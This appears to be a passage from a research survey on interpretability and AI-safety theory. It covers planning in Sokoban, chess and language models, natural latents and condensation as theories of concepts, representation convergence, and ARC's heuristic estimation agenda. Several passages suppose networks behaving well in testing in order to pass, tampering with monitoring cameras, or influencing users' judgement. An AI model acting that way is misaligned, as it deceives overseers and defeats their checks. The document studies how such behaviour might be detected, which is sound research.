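These experiments are easy to overinterpret because foresight, search and having a goal often go together in people, but a network could have foresight without the other two. A commuter who takes the same train every day has foresight because she knows where she will be at nine o'clock. If the train is cancelled and she compares the bus with a taxi, she is searching. If she keeps trying to get to work under many different conditions, she has a stable goal.

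Researchers have found foresight that affects behaviour in all three settings, including a deployed language model. The best evidence for search comes from the toy Sokoban network, where two routes are active at once and one suppresses the other. Cruz's results suggest that Leela's network may also compare lines of play. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate rhymes active at once, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that it evaluated the lines each would lead to.

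None of the experiments shows that a network has a stable goal of the kind that worries Demski and Garrabrant. The Sokoban network still plans to push boxes onto targets when researchers add extra boxes or make walls appear. But that test doesn't distinguish the intended goal from others that happen to coincide with it, as a maze with blue doors and red objects would. In the poems, the planned word matters for only one line, and an overseer would be much more concerned about an aim that lasted across many tasks.

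Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal might never produce any one word that reveals it. Researchers would then have to start from something broader, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and trace its causes back through the network. Hanna and Ameisen say researchers have done little work of this kind.

### What the experimenters took from theory

Agent foundations helped motivate this research. Garrabrant co-wrote the paper on learned optimization, and MIRI supported it. Jenner and colleagues cite the risk that paper describes, as do the Sokoban researchers at FAR.AI. But the experimenters mostly had other reasons for choosing where to look. Jenner and colleagues looked at the squares of future moves because Leela's network scores each move from the activations at that move's two squares. Bush and colleagues chose their probes to fit Sokoban's grid. Lindsey and colleagues found planning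 although they had expected improvisation.

The theory most influenced what Taufeeque and colleagues did after they found the paths. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a network is trained on from the one it uses, which gives researchers a reason to compare path strength with the training reward.

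## Whether a network's concepts can be matched to ours

Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plans because people already have the concepts of a box, a target and a route. A network that models much more of the world might use concepts that people don't have. To read such a network, people would have to translate its ontology, or set of concepts, into their own, much as an agent in an ontological crisis has to translate between its old and new models of the world.

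### Why translation could fail

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two theories can make exactly the same predictions but have very different internal structures. Suppose two soil sensors each read "wet" half the time and agree 90% of the time. Alice explains this with one hidden quantity, which always equals the first sensor's reading and which the second sensor copies with a 10% error rate. Bob's hidden quantity always equals the second sensor's reading, and in his model the first sensor makes the errors. The two models assign the same probability to every pair of readings, but someone who knows Bob's quantity can guess Alice's correctly only 90% of the time.

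Translation usually works better than this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the possible meanings before they hear the words. Engineers can also merge parts of different neural networks with some success. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when a translation is guaranteed to exist.

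### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that give the same probabilities to two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. They define two conditions on a latent Λ. The first is mediation, which means that the observations are independent of each other once Λ is known:

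$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and ε is zero in the exact case. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to being one. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in a well-separated chunk.

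Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, she can work out its value from any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Mediation means that Bob's latent contains all the information the two observations share. Alice's latent can be recovered from either observation, so it is part of that shared information.

They also proved that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, since *X*₂ gives no further information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. He could equally use *X*₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover both choices, her latent has to be recoverable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

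The result still holds approximately if the conditions do. Suppose the observations still share ε_med bits of information once Bob's latent is known, and either one leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Then

$$H(\Lambda^{A}\mid\Lambda^{B})\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The coin has an unknown bias, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. A simpler quantity is whether the first batch contained more heads or more tails. The majority is nearly always the same in the second batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, almost all of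 it from coins that are close to fair. According to the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can work out that majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't explain that. The exact bias does satisfy mediation, but it can't be recovered from either batch, since 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin determine it only to within about 0.03. A compromise is to divide the possible biases into ten equal bands and record only the band. By a rough calculation, either batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, and the band explains about 3 of the nearly 4 bits that the batches have in common. Narrower bands would explain more but be harder to recover.

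Suppose Alice uses these bands, while Bob stores the first batch and predicts the second from it. Bob has no concept of bias, but Alice can still work out her band from what he has stored, with about 0.3 bits of uncertainty. This is reassuring about whether the information is there, but less so about interpretability, because the translation could be arbitrarily complicated, as with Nayebi's matching memories. Wentworth and Lorell have an intuition, which they have not proved, that systems with limited room will favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest quantity that satisfies mediation.

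The soil sensors have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of readings are possible, so the only quantity that can always be worked out from either reading alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the sensors usually agree. The obvious candidate is whether the soil is wet. If each sensor is wrong about 5% of the time, this explains the agreement completely, but either reading alone leaves about 0.3 of the original one bit of uncertainty about it. With a hundred such sensors at each end of the field, either group would be enough to tell whether the soil was wet, so wetness would be very nearly a natural latent. The guarantee therefore suits concepts that leave many separate traces, which an AI system's aim on a single occasion might not do.

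### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept that covers all the observations, whereas people use many concepts with different scopes. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski's commentary, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory by describing an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them using notebooks. Tags on each notebook show which questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. An efficient set of notebooks minimizes the amount of text the clerk fetches, regardless of how much text is stored or how much thinking the clerk has to do.

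Ordinary data compression minimises the length of the whole record, which can turn it into an unreadable mess. The information desk instead rewards putting facts that several answers share into a notebook of their own. Formally, the answers are given variables *X*, and each notebook is a latent $\Lambda_S$, where *S* is its set of tags. The cost of asking a set of questions *A* is

$$\text{cost}(A)=\sum_{S\cap A\neq\varnothing}H\big(\Lambda_S\mid\text{all }\Lambda_T\text{ with }T\supsetneq S\big)\;\ge\;H(X_A)$$

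The sum covers every notebook the clerk has to fetch, counting only the information each one adds to the notebooks that have all its tags and at least one more. The sum can never be less than the information in the answers, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible set of questions.

In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example in which a coin flip decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Three words follow, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One way to organise this is to give each word its own two-bit notebook. Answering a question about the first two words then requires reading four bits, although the words contain only three bits between them, because both notebooks record the topic. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, each word needs only one more bit, and every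 question requires reading exactly as many bits as its answer contains. If the topic notebook were not tagged with the first word, that word's own notebook would have to record the topic again, which would bring the waste back.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must match. For any set of tags, the notebooks that have at least those tags together contain the same information in both systems. He also proved an approximate version, in which some of a concept's information may have leaked into neighbouring notebooks.

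Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that natural latents are a special case of condensation. A natural latent can serve as the notebook with every tag, alongside one notebook for each observation. The paper also gives conditions for perfect condensation, one of which is that each latent can be worked out from any single variable it contributes to, just as any one of Kirchner's words reveals the topic.

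Some data can't be condensed well. Suppose two bits are random, and a third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No single bit reveals anything about another, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. With one notebook for each bit, answering a question about all three requires reading three bits, although they contain only two bits of information. Demski says that in some cases even approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

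Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, relaxes the requirement that one observation should reveal a concept. His example has many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum gives little information about either die, but someone who sees enough sums can work out the biases. Under suitable conditions, the latents in two such models still match one to one. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a low enough cost guarantees that most of these conditions hold. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples, and he describes a natural one where the latents don't match one to one. A random walk moves up or down one step at a time. One model might summarise it by its position halfway through, then a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and so on, while another uses different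 times. No position in the first model corresponds to exactly one in the second, though a few positions in one are enough to estimate any position in the other.

Demski's main reservation is that condensation, like the older models of rationality that logical induction was meant to improve on, ignores how much computation is needed. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), he notes that the agreement depends on both agents starting with the same given variables. Anyone applying the theorem to a network therefore has to know which questions its concepts are organised to answer. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory goes too far in suggesting that there is one correct way to represent the world, although Demski observes that Eisenstat's mathematics currently implies the same.

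Any theory of concepts also has to relate different levels of description, such as a gas's temperature and the speeds of its molecules. Causal graphs, the usual tool for describing what influences what, work best when all the variables are at one level. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) developed an alternative that can also include variables fully determined by others, such as the total of two dice. It distinguishes between independence that comes from a system's structure and independence that depends on particular probabilities. Two dice are independent of each other however they are loaded. The first die is also independent of whether the total is 7 if both dice are fair, but not if the second die is loaded. The framework gives researchers a way to relate levels, but it doesn't show that a network and a person will use the same ones.

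### Measured similarity between networks

In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat said people had so far only observed that different networks learn representations that correspond to some degree, both to each other and to human concepts, and that he wanted to explain why. The best-known statement of this observation is the platonic representation hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed it in 2024, suggesting that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

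One such measure counts shared neighbours. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, she finds the ten others whose activations in a vision model are closest to its own, then the ten captions whose activations in a language model are closest to those of its caption. If four of those ten captions belong to the ten pictures she found, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% by chance. She then averages the overlap across all the pictures.

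Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, and the best of 2,304 meaningless scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data, so that items no longer corresponded, and measuring how much similarity remained. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity in larger models then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but survived for measures based on neighbours. Larger models were increasingly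 similar in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

The correction may be misleading too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of pretrained vision and language models and ran simplified theoretical models thousands of times. They conclude that correcting the best match over all layers can by itself remove a trend, so whether whole representations converge remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what the representations are converging on. Most of these tests use still pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied models that predict the results of actions, which matter more to anyone looking for plans.

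Even a firm result about neighbours would be far from a translation, because two networks could both place wolves near dogs without either having a quantity that stands for dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that similarity scores might reflect accidental correlations. It suggests examining what a representation does when the system performs a task, as the interventions on chess and Sokoban networks did.

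Evidence about human concepts is also mixed. *Asking without Telling* (2020) studied BERT and ELMo, two widely used early language models. It trained a probe on a yes-or-no question but made the probe sort examples into unnamed groups first, so that the groups came from the activations and not from a list of human categories. Some groups matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others went beyond the standard labels, for example by separating large numbers from small ones, a distinction people can easily understand.

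Theorists outside agent foundations have tried to predict what form such concepts take. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that hidden concepts $z_i$ generate text, that a text *x* almost completely reveals them, and that the possible next words are varied enough. It proves that a language model's activations are then approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of the concepts:

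$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1\mid x),\,\log p(z_2\mid x),\dots\big]+b$$

If the assumptions hold, this result gives researchers more information about where to look than the theorem on natural latents does, because it specifies how the activations encode the concepts. But one of those assumptions is that the text came from a definite set of concepts, and the result doesn't establish that people would recognise them.

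### First tests on trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell's paper includes no experiment on a neural network, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to find natural latents in a deployed system. The closest work is Kirchner's test of condensation on toy transformers and GPT-2 small, an old research model that OpenAI released openly.

Kirchner first trained a four-layer toy transformer on the three-word data. A probe recovered the topic perfectly but did not reveal its scope, meaning which words the topic was about. Kirchner determined the scope by checking which words carried information about the topic. Interpretability researchers usually treat a concept as a direction in the activations, so the theory contributes the idea that a concept also needs a scope.

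Kirchner then compared three ways of finding concepts in activations: sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which the activations vary most) and random directions as a control. He turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept, gave it a scope, and calculated how many bits the concepts saved compared with storing every word separately. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, including with GPT-2 small, where its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a".

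Principal component analysis outperformed the sparse autoencoder on a third test, in which GPT-2 small read five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The task was to identify which of 50 possible words had been repeated, which requires about 5.6 bits of information. Each of the sparse autoencoder's features detected a single word, so the four features that Kirchner allowed carried only about 0.6 bits in total. Principal component analysis divided the words into broader groups, and its four features carried more. Neither method is therefore best for every concept, and researchers can use the score to choose between them for a particular task.

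Kirchner didn't test Eisenstat's theorem itself, and calls this the biggest gap in the work. One test would be to train two sparse autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points and, if both score well, check whether they find the same concepts with the same scopes. The theory also needs a sensible choice of given variables. Kirchner used word positions, which suit stories that begin in similar ways. On random passages from the web, no method beat storing each word separately by more than about 0.1 bits, perhaps because what the passages have in common isn't tied to particular positions. Kirchner suggests using grammatical units such as phrases instead.

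## Whether an explanation of a network can yield a formal estimate

Kirchner's score measures how much space a set of concepts saves, but an overseer also needs to know what the network will do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation whose executive director is Paul Christiano, wants to turn explanations of networks into numbers, such as the probability that a network will cause a catastrophe. Once the network's weights are fixed and its possible inputs are exactly defined, this probability is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. Nobody has time to run the network on every input, so uncertainty about the probability is logical uncertainty.

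### Arguments that fall short of proof

Mathematicians often make good guesses about quantities they can't calculate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to make this kind of reasoning precise. Its main ingredient is a default guess about two quantities when nothing is known about how they are related:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

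Their first example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If *x* being prime is independent of *x* + 2 being prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln *N*)². Near 10,000 this is roughly 1 in 85, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The expected number of pairs up to *N* grows without limit, which suggests there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

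A new consideration can overturn a heuristic argument like this one. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes *x* for which *x* + 1 is also prime, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

For twin primes, the known corrections are smaller. If *x* is odd, *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, whereas it would be 4/9 if they were independent, so the estimate falls to 1.5 times the original. Allowing for every other prime in the same way brings it down to about 1.32 times the original, which appears to agree with the experimental data. The first correction was valid but moved the estimate further from 1.32. Christiano and colleagues accept that good arguments sometimes make an estimate worse.

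A proof must rule out every correlation or coincidence that could make its conclusion false, while a heuristic argument accounts only for those that someone has noticed. A proof checker therefore gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments and always returns a best guess. It must accept a set because no single heuristic argument is conclusive.

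They list six properties that such an estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six. One is that its estimates should add up properly. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. An estimator that always picks the midpoint of the proven range gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These add up to 2 instead of 1, so a bookmaker could make a sure profit from them.

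Logical inductors also give probabilities to unproved sentences, but they learn from cases that have already been proved. If a pattern has held in every case so far, the probability of the next case rises, even if nobody knows why the pattern holds. Christiano and colleagues want a reason why the answer should be what it is, so they distinguish their kind of reasoning from inferring that there are more twin primes because many have been observed. Their estimator also doesn't have to find the arguments it uses, whereas a logical inductor has to work out its probabilities without being given any.

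### From training to an estimate of catastrophe

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates. During a network's training, a program would detect structure as it forms in the weights and convert it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the inputs to calculate how likely the network is to fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate, even if they had never seen a catastrophic output.

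The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million runs of the network, whereas seeing all three conditions together even once would take about 10¹⁸. But if the explanation were wrong and the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

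ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would process them instead. ARC's goal therefore differs from that of most interpretability researchers. If it succeeded, people would have a reliable estimate of the chance that a network causes a catastrophe, but they might still not know what the network represents or aims at.

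### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For a yes-or-no output that is evenly split, 10,000 runs give a typical error of half a percentage point.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation π that is not much longer than the list of weights. Let *M* be a network with weights θ, and let *G* be the estimator. The requirement is

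$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

Here *x* is the part of the input to average over, and *c* is a randomly chosen context, which works like a question about the network. The context is needed because, with only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

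A good explanation would be no use if nobody could find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which another program builds the explanation during training, in about as much time as training takes. This would roughly double the computation that training requires.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. He illustrates it with the fraction of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone factors 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 qualify. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator counts the 520 but keeps its default guess of one half for the other billion or so, which gives

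$$\frac{520+\tfrac12\,(2^{30}-1000)}{2^{30}}\approx 50.000002\%$$

The mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth here. The estimator may check randomly chosen numbers, as long as its estimate doesn't rely on the rest being like them.

This rule can also produce inaccurate estimates. If a network outputs 1 on every input and the default guess is 0, a mechanistic estimator that checks a hundred inputs still gives an average close to 0, while sampling correctly gives 1. The estimator can do better only if the explanation includes a reason for the constant output. ARC therefore relies on a second conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever a computation does something very surprising, there is a structural reason for it.

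ARC wants the rule because a network might behave well in testing in order to pass. Winer also applies it to parts of the network, so one may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 samples. He doesn't think examining neurons one at a time is enough, since a deceptive plan would depend on how they interact. He informally treats a probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, which is close to the idea behind a logical inductor's prices.

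For very rare events, matching the accuracy of sampling is too easy. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero already has a tiny squared error. If the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, guessing zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, while sampling with 1,000 runs has one of about 10⁻¹². The guess's error is a million times smaller, but the guess gives an overseer no useful information. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, which it must do to be useful for safety.

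### Wide random networks

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes networks with randomly chosen weights and estimates their average output over normally distributed inputs without running them.

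A small network shows how this is possible. Suppose two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden unit computes 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ and replaces negative results with zero. The sum has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation σ is 5. For any normal quantity with mean 0, the average after replacing negative values with zero is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

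which is about 2.0 for this unit. A second unit does the same with *x*₁ alone and has an average of 0.4. If the network's output is the first unit minus twice the second, its average is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2.

With more layers the calculation is no longer exact, because the activations that enter the second hidden layer are not normally distributed and depend on one another. Wu and colleagues describe these activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from being normally distributed. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, keeping only those up to some order *K*. A higher *K* gives a more accurate estimate but takes more time.

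For a network with *n* units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes only about *n*/ε², so its advantage grows with the width. The theorem covers networks of a fixed depth and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/*n*². It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes the commonly used ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the theorem to cover it. The error is an average over random choices of weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover weights chosen to defeat the algorithm.

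They tested the algorithm on networks that do use the usual rule, with four hidden layers of 256 units. It was more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, over budgets that differed by a factor of ten million. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations. However, it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware. It also copes less well with depth. With *L* hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance, is at most

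$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $c_K$ depends only on *K*. At *K* = 3, doubling the depth would make this limit eight times larger.

The results on rare events matter more for safety. Sampling with *N* runs is almost useless for events much rarer than 1 in *N*. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with similar compute, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than 1 in *N*, which a guess of zero would not do. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this didn't work better than ordinary training.

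These are untrained toy networks. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The harder step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC has launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the algorithms for random networks.

### Proofs instead of estimates

Gross and colleagues took a stricter approach in 2024, using a mechanistic explanation of a network to help construct a compact proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound, so the proof's length and the bound's tightness together measure how good the explanation is.

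Suppose a network is supposed to output the larger of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Running it on all 10,000 pairs proves its exact accuracy, but longer inputs would have too many cases to run. An explanation might show that the network gives each number a score, that larger numbers get higher scores, and that the rest of the calculation can never outweigh the difference in scores when the numbers are at least two apart. A proof could then check the 100 scores and a limit on the effect of the rest of the calculation. This proof doesn't cover the 198 pairs whose numbers differ by exactly 1, so it guarantees an accuracy of only 98.02%, even if the network is always right. Someone who understood the rest of the calculation better could raise that figure.

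A proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out combines in the worst possible way. If a calculation has 10,000 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the terms are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a typical total is about 1. Heuristic estimates could therefore remain informative for networks too large for useful proofs. However, they lack the certainty that makes a proof attractive when a network might be deceptive.

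### Trained weights, real inputs and a definition of good behaviour

ARC's algorithm depends on random weights because they keep the activations close to a normal distribution. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. But Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which an explanation must identify structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

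His best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compression. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned without human examples, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed could reproduce its weights. Running that program would repeat the training, so the advice might also need longer programs that run faster.

Winer thinks the estimator's advice has to come from watching training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's method might then be of little use to outsiders who have only the weights of a deployed system.

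Another difficulty is that no analysis of a network's weights can show how often its users ask for help with homework. ARC therefore allows sampling to learn about the inputs, but not about the network. Winer justifies this by arguing that training may have shaped the weights to fool people, whereas nature was not shaped to do so. Suppose a network fails whenever a single input exceeds 4, and the inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. If 100 sampled inputs average 0.2, the estimated chance of failure is about 7 in 100,000. Running the network on the same 100 inputs would probably reveal no failures. But this estimate relies on knowing that the distribution is normal, and nobody has such a simple description of what people type into a chatbot.

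Finally, developers need a mathematical definition of the behaviour they want. In the simplest version of ARC's plan, other AI models would judge whether each output is catastrophic, but a more capable network might fool them. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. Developers could defer to the user's later judgement, but the AI system would then have an incentive to influence it. An accurate estimator would only make it easier to train a network towards whatever definition its developers chose, including a bad one.

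### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), he argues that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in its training text, and ARC has to accept this as a brute fact. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it would miss the deception it is looking for. Matolcsi saw no principled way to separate the two cases.

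He also worried about how the explanation-finding program would divide its effort. A network might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. Rewarding the program for deeper explanations might lead it to spend its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. Without that reward, it might not look for what causes the network's good behaviour.

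Other explanations refer to someone's goals. We can reasonably explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff want to stock them. But suppose an AI system guards a diamond that people monitor through cameras. "The system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the pictures equally well whether the system is protecting the diamond or has tampered with the cameras.

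In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, replied that the plan had changed and ARC no longer treats any fact about a computation as brute. If a network is playing chess against a known opponent, for example, ARC should be able to calculate from the weights how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a few games. Only facts about the data count as brute, and ARC prefers the simplest sufficient ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to qualify, but "This network always behaves nicely" is not, because it is about as complicated as the network itself.

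The reply also gives the explanation a new purpose, which is to describe the structure the network learned in training, whatever questions people later ask. The estimator would work out unimportant details only when a question required them. According to the reply, ARC would no longer need to decide in advance which behaviour is worth explaining, though it would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to include.

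This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but it makes the programme more ambitious, because ARC now has to explain everything a network computes. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method can avoid the problem of real data. Neither reply includes a result on a trained network. The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* have fewer than 1,500 weights, and nobody has yet interpreted them.

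In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems by running it, but he has no way to predict that rate from its weights. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
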